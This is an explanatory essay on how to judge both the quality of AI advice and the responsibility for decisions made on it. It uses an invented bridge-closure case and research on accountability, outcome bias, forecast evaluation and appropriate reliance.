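# Responsibility for a decision and the quality of the advice behind it

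## Two questions about one decision

When a person makes a decision on someone else's advice, two questions arise: how good the advice was, and who must answer for the decision. The second question, about responsibility, is an old one in law, medicine and government, and it now comes up whenever someone acts on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

An invented case shows the difference. A storm is approaching, and an official must decide whether to close a bridge. Closing it costs $50,000, and damage would cost $1,000,000. An AI system uses the official data to estimate a 2% chance of damage and recommends keeping the bridge open. The official keeps it open, and the storm damages it.

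Whether the advice was good depends on how well the recommendation fitted the question and the information available before the storm. Judging that takes an expected-cost calculation, which can be done without knowing the official's name or powers. Who answers for keeping the bridge open is a question about people's positions: who had the final say, who can demand an explanation, and what may happen to the person who gives it.

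Even if everyone agrees that the advice was sound, the city council still wants to know why the bridge stayed open, and it can't work out whom to ask from the quality of the advice. That the advice was sound is at most part of the explanation given by whoever has to explain the decision. If a duty engineer had made the decision instead of the official, with the same forecast and recommendation, the advice would have been exactly as good, but the council might have a different person to question. If the official had stayed in charge but the advice had been poor, say because the system used last year's river levels, the official's authority would have been the same. Whether that authority is what makes someone answerable needs a separate argument, which no finding about the forecast can supply.

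### Adviser and decision-maker

Psychologists who study advice-taking call this arrangement a judge–advisor system. The "judge" is the decision-maker, who weighs the information and makes the final choice. The adviser supplies information, suggestions or a recommendation but has no vote, unlike a member of a committee, which decides together. The definition doesn't depend on rank, so someone who asks a friend which flat to rent is a decision-maker with an adviser. In most of the experiments, researchers assign the two roles at random, so the participants need to differ only in who has the right to decide.

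The adviser need not be human either. Researchers who examined a military decision aid that filtered large amounts of battlefield data treated the software as the adviser and the commanding officer as the judge. In the bridge case, only the official could accept, change or reject the recommendation. If the system had lowered the barriers by itself, with nobody able to stop it, it would not have been an adviser, even if its makers called it one.

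Research on advice also distinguishes four things an adviser may offer: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information about the options, and help with the process of deciding. The official received both information (the 2% figure) and a recommendation ("keep it open"). An accurate figure can accompany a poor recommendation. The motives researchers have cited for taking advice include wanting to get the answer right and wanting to spread responsibility for the decision. Whether a decision-maker can spread responsibility by taking advice depends on what "responsibility" means.

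### Five ways of being responsible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". In the version that *Hart on Responsibility* quotes, the captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, and he was also responsible for the loss of the ship because he got drunk every night of the voyage. The first "responsible" refers to a duty that came with his post, and the second to a cause. Hart distinguished four senses of the word, which were role, causal, liability and capacity. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt his scheme to AI systems. They take capacity (understanding, reasoning, self-control) for granted in people and treat legal liability and moral responsibility separately. For the bridge, it helps to distinguish five things: causal contribution, role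 responsibility, liability, accountability and blameworthiness.

Causal contribution is the difference that someone's part made to what was done. Porter and colleagues use a lenient test for causes, which lawyers call the NESS test. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, even if it is not the only cause or the most important one. The storm passes the test, and so does the official's choice, assuming that a closed bridge would have come through the storm unharmed. The system's recommendation passes if it tipped the official towards keeping the bridge open, and fails if the official had already decided to do so and would not have listened to any other advice.

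None of this is an accusation, though people often hear it as one. Porter and colleagues cite an NHS England document that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They think this worry is overstated, because on their account causation is necessary but not sufficient for either liability or moral responsibility. There are cases, however, where causation isn't necessary. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a captain who is responsible for everything that happens on the ship and a parent who is responsible for a child's behaviour, and *What's my role?* (2024) adds that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The law, for example, can make employers pay for wrongs their employees commit. The causation requirement therefore fits a person's own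 fault better than it fits every rule that makes one person answer for another.

Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that attach to a position. The official had the duty to decide whether the bridge should stay open before the storm arrived, and regardless of what the storm then did. An AI system can have a role only in a more limited sense. Porter and colleagues hold that it can have tasks, such as estimating the chance of damage, but no moral or legal duties, because they regard it as neither a moral agent nor a legal person. They also list criteria for assigning roles to people fairly: the role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If a bridge official is instructed both to keep traffic moving in all conditions and to close the bridge at the first sign of danger, the role fails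 the last criterion.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty. The official is liable for the damage only if the facts satisfy a legal rule, and giving the order is not enough by itself. Porter and colleagues consider negligence the branch of common law most pertinent to AI. It requires that the person owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge.

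Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision and to bear consequences if it falls short. Bovens (2007) defines it similarly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of public bodies in the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must give the forum an account, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The official is therefore accountable if a body such as the city council can require the official to explain why the bridge stayed open and can act on the explanation.

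Under Bovens's definition, publishing information is not enough, so a public log of the system's forecasts would not make anyone accountable unless some forum could question a person about them. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because forums often approve of what they examine and sometimes reward it. The official is therefore still accountable if the council hears them out and concludes that the decision was right. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, makes a similar point about responsibility in general, and criminal responsibility in particular. Responsibility exists within a practice in which some person or body holds someone responsible for something, so an account of it has to identify that person or body.

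Moral philosophers use "accountability" more narrowly. Gary Watson separated two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability, and David Shoemaker later added answerability as a third kind. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, explains the three through the reactions that suit them:

- Attributability concerns character, and the reactions are admiration and disdain. Someone might disdain the official as a careless person.
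- Answerability concerns judgment. Its question is "Why did you do that (instead of this)?", and the reactions are pride and regret.
- Accountability concerns the regard a person shows for others, and the reactions are gratitude and anger.

Watson likewise ties accountability to the demands that people make of one another and their adverse responses when someone fails to meet them. He makes attributability a precondition of accountability, whereas Shoemaker holds that none of his three kinds of responsibility requires any other, but both understand accountability in terms of moral responses between people. In the wider, institutional sense that suits public decisions, an official who showed every regard for others, and whom nobody has reason to resent, may still have to appear before the council. Writers on AI do not consistently distinguish these terms. For example, *Bad, mad, and cooked*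 (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as defining moral responsibility by asking who is accountable or answerable.

The official is blameworthy, meaning deserving of blame, only if the decision fell short of what one could expect of a person in that post and no excuse covers the failure. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may be blameless. Following P. F. Strawson, the entry also distinguishes excuses from exemptions. An excuse shows that a normal, responsible person did not act with ill will or disregard on this occasion. An exemption applies to someone, such as a small child, from whom one cannot reasonably demand better.

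It is possible to question someone without blaming them. Shoemaker reports Watson's example of a person who asks a partner, "You seemed so distant last night. What's up?" The speaker expects a response but is not accusing the partner of anything. A council can likewise question the official without making an accusation.

### Control and knowledge

According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually hold that a person is open to praise or blame for an action if and only if the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The entry also describes some philosophers who treat knowledge as a component of control, and others who deny that there is any separate knowledge condition. Montminy (2021) rejects both challenges in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*. Some philosophers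 also doubt the control condition, because they think an action can reflect badly on a person who did not control it.

The control condition requires that the person acted freely. On a common reading, the person must have been able to do otherwise, and an official who kept the bridge open at gunpoint would not meet the condition. Porter and colleagues use this condition to exclude AI systems, arguing that such systems cannot choose to act differently.

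Harry Frankfurt challenged the common reading in 1969 with a thought experiment that can be applied to the bridge. In this version, a superior wants the bridge open and is ready to interfere with the official's deliberation at the first sign of a decision to close it. The official does not know this and keeps the bridge open for their own reasons, so the superior never interferes. The official could not have decided otherwise and yet seems responsible. Critics reply that the superior can be certain what the official will do only if something already determines the choice, and in that case people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not accept that the official is responsible. If nothing determines the choice, the official may have had an alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from such cases that responsibility depends on "guidance control", which a person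 has when the action comes from the person's own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. On their view, it matters whether the official, deliberating in the same way, could have recognized a good reason to close the bridge if there had been one.

The knowledge condition has more parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an example. John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John must plausibly have been aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and the alternatives open to him. If the bridge official had read the forecast and knew both costs, then the official knew that the order would keep the bridge open, that serious damage might follow, and that closing was possible. A 2% chance is small, but someone who knows of it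 knows about the danger. Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee what happens. Some require a belief that this particular kind of harm might result, while others require only a belief that someone might be harmed. Many require that the harm be reasonably foreseeable, meaning that the person could and should have foreseen it.

If John took the button for a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. Most philosophers think it doesn't if the ignorance is his own fault. Holly Smith called the earlier lapse that leads to such ignorance a "benighting act". For example, John may have thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign that explained what the button does. The official would commit a similar lapse by not reading a notice that the system's forecasts don't account for the age of the bridge's piers.

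Michael Zimmerman and others have followed this reasoning to the uncomfortable conclusion that many ordinary failures to check are blameless. If blame requires awareness, the official deserves blame for leaving the notice unread only if the official knew at the time that this was wrong, or was ignorant of that through some earlier fault. That earlier fault must itself trace back to knowing wrongdoing, and many ordinary failures to check do not. Their opponents answer that awareness need not be conscious. A babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, although the allergy never came to mind. On that view, an official who had learned of the system's blind spot in training but did not think of it on the night of the storm could not plead ignorance.

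## Judging the advice by what could be known when it was given

An adviser can work only with the information available at the time, so anyone who judges the advice later has to start from that same information. By then the reviewer usually knows how things turned out, which makes the order of the questions important. For the bridge, a reviewer could ask:

1. What did the official ask, and what information did the system have?
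2. Did the recommendation follow from that information?
3. Did the system state how uncertain the estimate was, and what the alternatives were?
4. What happened afterwards, and is it a reason to go back over the first three answers?

It helps to write down the answers to the first three questions before reading the damage report. Information available to the official but not to the system, such as a phone call from an inspector, is relevant to judging the official's decision but not the quality of the advice.

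The answer to the third question can change the verdict even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose closing the bridge for only the three worst hours would have cost $15,000 and protected it just as well as closing it all night. If the system had information about this option and left it out, the advice was poor, because the official never got to consider the cheapest way to avoid the damage.

### The expected-cost calculation

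With only the two original options, keeping the bridge open has an expected cost of $20,000 (a 2% chance of losing $1,000,000), while closing it costs $50,000 for certain. Keeping it open is cheaper on average, so the recommendation was right given its inputs. On any single night, the damage would cost either nothing or $1,000,000. Over 100 such nights, the city would expect to pay about $2 million for damage if the official always kept the bridge open, compared with $5 million if the official always closed it.

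The two options have the same expected cost when the chance of damage is 5%, which is $50,000 divided by $1,000,000. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the general rule that a user gains most from a probability forecast by taking protective action whenever the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. A reviewer therefore needs to settle only whether the data supported a probability above 5%. Whether they supported 2% or 3% makes no difference, since the recommendation would be the same.

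The calculation assumes that closing the bridge prevents all the damage, that the two sums cover everything that matters, and that the city wants only to minimise its average cost. If the loss were $5 million, perhaps because people might be hurt, the break-even chance would fall to 1%, and closing would be the better choice on the same 2% forecast.

### Why one storm cannot grade a forecast

After the damage, someone will say that 2% was obviously too low. A common way to check such a claim is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting damage as 1 and no damage as 0. Lower scores are better. Here is how the system compares with a rival that forecasts 10% before every storm:

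| Forecast | Score on a night with damage | Score on a night without damage | Average over 100 nights, two with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.026 |

On the night of the damage, the rival has the better score. Over 100 nights with two failures, the number expected if the true chance is 2%, the system does better because the rival scores slightly worse on each of the 98 nights without damage. Judging by a single failure therefore favours the worse forecaster. An adviser who predicted certain damage before every storm would have scored a perfect 0 on the night of the damage but a very poor 0.98 over the hundred nights.

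A run of 100 nights can also mislead, but is much less likely to. The rival comes out ahead only if storms damage the bridge on more than six of those nights. If the true chance of damage is 2% and the storms are independent, that happens in fewer than one run in 200. A reviewer who doubts the 2% figure should therefore ask for the system's record on similar nights.

### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by its result even when they have all the relevant information the decision-maker had. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this in five experiments that gave participants both that information and the outcome.

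In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no showed the same bias.

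The second experiment, with 41 participants, tested whether the bias arises because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Participants' ratings of the arguments supported this for physicians' decisions about surgery, but not for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests. Baron and Hershey concluded that attention could explain only part of the bias.

Participants judging a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the certain $200, their ratings depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated that choice 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3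 if it would have won.

In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician had no further information and did not perform the surgery. They also left out the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count. A smaller bias remained, both in ratings of the decision and in predictions of the physician's future competence.

The fifth experiment most closely resembles deciding whether to trust an adviser again. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks on behalf of both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. If both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. If both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. The students trusted the classmate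 more after two wins, but switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck has few red ones.

These samples were small, especially in the first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants and a preregistered analysis plan. This time each person saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. When the physician had made the decision, the gap was 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

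Most of the students in Baron and Hershey's original study thought that outcomes should not count, whereas most of the online participants in the replication thought they should. Only 44 of the online participants disagreed, and they still rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96). Many people may therefore judge by results on principle rather than by mistake. Aiyer and colleagues note that they used a single scenario and had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome. Without such a group, they cannot tell whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

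The evidence is less consistent for moral ratings. In an earlier experiment, chance outcomes changed people's ratings of how ethical a decision was, but the main preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce that result.

Hindsight bias is a related error in judging the probability. Once people know that something happened, they think it was more predictable than it was. A council member with outcome bias accepts the 2% figure but still marks the advice down, while one with hindsight bias comes to believe the figure should have been 20%. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to separate the two errors, but a real reviewer can easily commit both.

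In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments about flood precautions. Three quarters of the participants who reviewed the evidence beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify more precautions. Among those who reviewed parallel evidence after a flood, a majority called the decision not to take them negligent. According to Temple Law School's account of the experiment, *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the first group wanted the city to hire bridge tenders, against 56.9% of the two groups who knew about the accident. One of those two groups had heard a judge warn about hindsight, but both gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood than the people judging in advance. A reviewer who resolves to ignore the outcome may therefore fail to, which is another reason to write down the first three answers early.

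### How much one outcome should count

An outcome can still be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that if a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some indication that the warning signs were there. They think it reasonable for a reviewer with no other information to suspect at first that a disaster came from a bad decision. They designed their experiments to rule out this justification by telling participants everything relevant.

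The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, giving two reasons why it can be rational to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. The first is that outsiders rarely have all the evidence. A long-serving railway employee has seen things that a jury's briefing leaves out. Since evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, a derailment suggests that some of what the employee saw pointed to danger.

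His second reason applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because it may be hard to tell what the evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone who analyses data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives a 99.9% chance of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.1%. If an exposed person develops the cancer, the analyst should become more confident in the first version. Hedden doubts the objection that a perfect reasoner would always be sure what the evidence supports, and adds that people who are unsure should take the outcome into account anyway.

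Hedden's argument is a good reply to anyone who wants reviewers to ignore outcomes altogether. It is a weaker defense of the participants in the roulette experiment, who knew the odds and had nothing to learn from a spin of the wheel. He also grants that people can shift their opinion further than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have had a similar dispute. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied to a later article in which Hershey and Baron argued that research had failed to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz thought their argument fallacious, and held that one can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether they are wrong to judge that way.

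In *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin uses Bayes's rule to explain how large a shift is justified. Under the rule, a person multiplies the odds they gave a hypothesis beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An outcome that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

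In one of her examples, a police officer shot a driver and said the driver had made a quick movement, as if reaching for a weapon. The driver had no weapon. The majority of the appeal court held that this was irrelevant because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges replied that it bore on what the officer had seen, since it could help a jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

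For the bridge, suppose a reviewer is considering two hypotheses: the data supported a 2% chance of damage, as the system estimated, or they supported 10%, in which case the expected loss was $100,000 and the system should have recommended closing. Damage is five times as likely on the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 5. A reviewer who had put the chance of such an error at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 5 to 9 after the damage, or about 36%. The system is still more likely to have been right than wrong. If the bridge had survived, the reviewer should have gone only from 10% to about 9%, because survival was likely on either hypothesis and would therefore have been very little evidence that the advice was good.

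The less a reviewer knows about how the advice was produced, the more the damage changes their estimate of the chance of error. Someone who has already checked the data and the calculation might put that chance at 1%, and the damage would raise it only to about 5%. Someone who has seen only the words "keep it open" has much more reason for suspicion. The sensible response to a 36% chance of error is to check the system's records, because they can usually settle whether there was an error, which the storm alone can't.

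### Accurate, reasonable and useful advice

Advice can be good in one sense but not in another. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it benefits the people who use it) in weather forecasts. A nervous adviser who believes the chance of damage is 2% but reports 10%, to avoid being caught out, is not consistent. The exaggeration also does harm, because it raises the figure above the 5% line and the official closes the bridge unnecessarily.

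For advice in general, quality corresponds to accuracy and value to usefulness. Reasonableness differs from both because it depends on whether a recommendation follows from the information available when the adviser gave it. If a river gauge had failed that afternoon without anyone noticing, the system's 2% estimate could be reasonable but badly wrong. An adviser who wrote down 2% out of habit, without looking at the data, might be right but would not have been reasonable.

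Murphy notes that value does not always rise with accuracy when accuracy is measured too simply. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of damage to the bridge on the ten worst nights out of 100 and 0% on the rest, and both failures happen on two of those ten nights. The 60% is far too high, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.032, worse than the 0.0196 of a system that forecasts 2% every night. But an official who followed this forecaster would close the bridge ten times, at a total cost of $500,000, and avoid both failures. An official who followed the more accurate system would never close it, and the city would pay $2 million for damage. The less accurate forecaster is more useful because the 60% forecasts identify the nights on which closing is worthwhile.

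Advice can also be accurate and well reasoned but serve a goal that the decision-maker doesn't hold. Suppose the system's designers built it to minimise the total cost of closures and repairs. But the bridge carries the only road to a hospital, and the official has instructions to keep the chance of losing the bridge below 1% in any storm. A 2% chance exceeds that limit, so the official ought to close the bridge, even though the system's recommendation to keep it open is correct for minimising cost.

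How a reviewer should grade that advice depends on the first question, about what the official asked and what information the system had. If the system had the 1% limit, its recommendation did not follow from its information and the advice was bad. If nobody had entered the limit, the system gave a sound answer to the wrong question, and whoever framed the question made the mistake. The third question applies in either case. ECMWF points out that users differ in how much false alarms and missed events matter to them, so the same probability can call for different actions. An official who received only the words "keep it open" could not have seen that the recommendation conflicted with the 1% limit. The official could have seen this if the advice had included the 2% estimate and a note that the recommendation counted only closure and repair costs.

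## Judging the decision to follow or reject the advice

A decision-maker can be right to reject good advice, because they may know something the adviser does not. Suppose an inspector finds cracks in one of the bridge's piers on the afternoon before the storm. The official reads the inspector's report, but nobody enters it into the AI system. Given the cracks, the chance of damage is 10%, but the system still estimates 2% and recommends keeping the bridge open.

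At 10%, the expected loss from keeping the bridge open is $100,000, twice the cost of closing it. If the official still follows the recommendation to keep it open, the decision is poor even if the bridge survives the storm, as it will nine times out of ten. The advice is still good, because the system didn't have the report.

Reliance means following a recommendation, especially one that conflicts with one's own judgment. A reviewer judging reliance has to consider everything the decision-maker knew and how much reason they had to trust the adviser over their own judgment.

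Advice can be good or bad, and the decision to follow or reject it can be well or badly judged, so there are four combinations. The examples of bad advice below are adapted from two cases in *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper on when explanations help people who make decisions with AI advice.

| | Reliance well judged | Reliance badly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | The official has only the 2% forecast and keeps the bridge open, as the system recommends. | The official has read about the cracks and keeps the bridge open anyway. |
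| Bad advice | A camera picks the wrong exposure for a snowy scene, and a photographer who knows that snow misleads it overrides the setting. | A system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. It highlights the mark, and the doctor accepts the diagnosis without looking again. |

It can also be reasonable to follow bad advice. If the system used last year's river levels, but the official could not have noticed and had no evidence of danger, the official was right to trust a system with a good record. Rejecting good advice can be a mistake too. An official who closes the bridge because of a vague bad feeling spends $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. Even the doctor should not simply reject the diagnosis, because a system can be right for the wrong reason, as Fok and Weld point out.

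### Combining the advice with what one already knows

The case for closing the bridge depends on the 10% figure, which an official could easily get wrong by counting the same evidence twice. To raise the chance of damage from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 10% (1 to 9), the inspector's report must have raised the odds by a factor of about 5.4. Suppose the inspector's alarm came partly from the height of the river, which the system had already counted, and the cracks alone would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.8. Then an official who arrived at 10% and closed the bridge would have counted the river's height twice. The chance of damage would be less than 4%, and keeping the bridge open would still be cheaper.

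*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study the error known as correlation neglect. In the model, the benefit of AI advice is what it adds to the information the person already has, minus what the person loses by using it badly. A very accurate system may therefore add little if it mostly repeats what the person already knows.

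The result depends on how much the two sets of information overlap. When they overlap little, even people who double-count gain from the advice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak system makes their decisions worse, and only a capable enough system makes up for the double-counting. When the overlap is large, the person should either decide without the system or leave the decision to it, because a person with advice never does better than both the person alone and the system alone. These results come from a model in which people always make the same error, so they show how advice can do harm, but not how often it does.

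In experiments, people who had information that an algorithm lacked made a related error. In the first of three experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. As a result, they followed it too closely when their information was useful and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

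An official with the same habit might always give the system's figure three quarters of the weight. Averaging 2% and 10% this way gives 4%, so the bridge stays open. But there is no reason to average the two, because the 10% already accounts for everything behind the 2%. In the third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%. The official would likewise start from 2% and ask how much the cracks should change it. This requires knowing which information the system has already used, and the second experiment supports telling people this. Error was 25% lower among participants who could see which information the algorithm used, even though they couldn't see how it worked.

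People may also follow advice more readily because it appears to have independent support. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw what the photographs and the specifications each suggested. The researchers chose cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed. Still, seeing them agree made participants more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, while seeing them disagree made no difference. Agreement may well be a sign of accuracy outside the experiment, but an official who followed the system because its river and wind models agreed would need some evidence of that.

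### Why "follow it when it is correct" is a poor standard

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting a recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They object, among other things, that nobody can apply this standard when making the decision, because nobody yet knows whether the recommendation is correct. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky outcome.

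The outcome standard also builds outcome bias into the definition of good reliance, because identical decisions can count as right or wrong depending on what happens later. Suppose two people with the same details apply for loans, and an AI system predicts that both will repay. The lender approves both loans, but one borrower defaults. By this standard, the lender was right to rely on the system in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the applicants when the lender decided.

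Meeting the outcome standard doesn't guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both can always tell when the AI is right, so they follow it in those cases and sort the other images themselves. Their reliance is nearly perfect by the outcome standard, but Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake only 55%.

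Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting a recommendation when one can expect the AI to do better than oneself. Someone who has been right 60% of the time at a task and is unsure of an answer should go with an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. That choice was still right even if the AI turns out to have made one of its rare mistakes.

Someone who knows only the two parties' track records can do no better than follow the party with the better one, but someone who can also examine the particular case may do better, as the photographer does with snow. Whether to follow the advice can also depend on what it recommends. If a system rarely raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a problem, it makes sense to accept its alarms and check its all-clears.

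Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from experiments with AI explanations and found only five in which the explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone. In all five, participants could use the explanation to check the answer, for example by tracing a highlighted path through a maze. A list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend doesn't allow this kind of check.

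Fok and Weld describe the best strategy as relying on whoever is most likely to have the correct answer. That strategy can fail when some mistakes are worse than others. In the case with the inspector, the bridge has a 90% chance of surviving, so "keep it open" will most likely look correct afterwards. The official should still close the bridge, because the damage would cost 20 times as much as closing it. The better standard is to follow the recommendation if it has the best expected result given everything the decision-maker knows.

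### Following too often and following at the wrong times

A record of many decisions can show whether someone tends to use advice well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways of using advice badly: following it too often or too seldom, and following it in the wrong cases. An invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases shows how the method works. In each case, the person and the AI both answer, and then the person makes the final choice.

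| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the AI | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

Working alone, the person would get 70 cases right and the AI 80. The analysis has five steps:

1. Find the reliance level, which is the probability that the final choice matches the AI's answer, given that the AI and the person disagree. Cases of agreement don't count, because following the AI and following oneself then come to the same thing. Here there are 30 disagreements, so someone who sides with the AI in 20 of them has a reliance level of 67%.
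2. Find the rational baseline, which is the best score possible by always following the same party. Here it is 80, from always following the AI.
3. Find the rational benchmark. This is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and all the case information, and always follows whichever answer has the better expected result.
4. Work out the best score the ideal decision-maker could achieve with the real person's reliance level. The amount by which this falls short of the benchmark is the reliance loss, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom.
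5. Compare that score with the person's actual score. The difference is the discrimination loss, the cost of following the AI in the wrong cases.

The benchmark depends on how much the case information reveals about who is right. If it always reveals this, the benchmark is 90, because choosing correctly between the two answers fails only in the 10 cases that both got wrong. If it reveals nothing, the ideal decision-maker can do no better than always follow the AI, and the benchmark is 80.

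Someone who always follows the AI gets 80 answers right. Someone who follows it in a random 20 of the 30 disagreements can expect to get about 76.7 right. That is the sum of the 60 cases that the AI and the person both got right, two thirds of the 20 that only the AI got right, and one third of the 10 that only the person got right.

| | Correct answers | Loss if the case information shows who is right | Loss if it reveals nothing |
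|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 10, all reliance loss | None |
| Follows it in a random 20 of 30 disagreements | 76.7 | 13.3, all discrimination loss | 3.3, all reliance loss |

When the case information shows who is right, the ideal reliance level is 67%. The random follower has exactly this level and still does worse than the person who always follows the AI. An auditor who checked only how often people accepted the system's answers would therefore approve of the wrong person. When the case information reveals nothing, the person who always follows the AI has made no error of judgment, despite giving up a correct answer 10 times. (The table gives losses in cases. Guo and colleagues divide them by the gap between benchmark and baseline, but here that gap is zero when the information reveals nothing.)

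Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose a warning sign, such as a faulty sensor, is present in 12 of the 30 disagreements, and the person is right in eight of those and the AI in four. In the other 18, the AI is right in 16. If no other information helps, the best policy is to reject the AI's answer when the warning sign is present and follow it otherwise. This gives 84 correct answers, more than the person or the AI would get alone. Under this policy, the person rejects four correct answers from the AI and accepts two incorrect ones. A reviewer who graded by outcome would count all six as errors of reliance, although nobody with the same information could have done better.

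Beating the baseline is harder in practice than you would expect from these numbers. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments to find out what goes wrong when people decide whether to follow advice. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with AI help, and suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this barely hurt their performance. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They needed help telling which of its answers to doubt, which a general warning to trust it less would not have given them.

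The other two reanalyses gave different results. When Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. These participants had a lower reliance loss than the others but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first may therefore help people follow advice about as often as they should without helping them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

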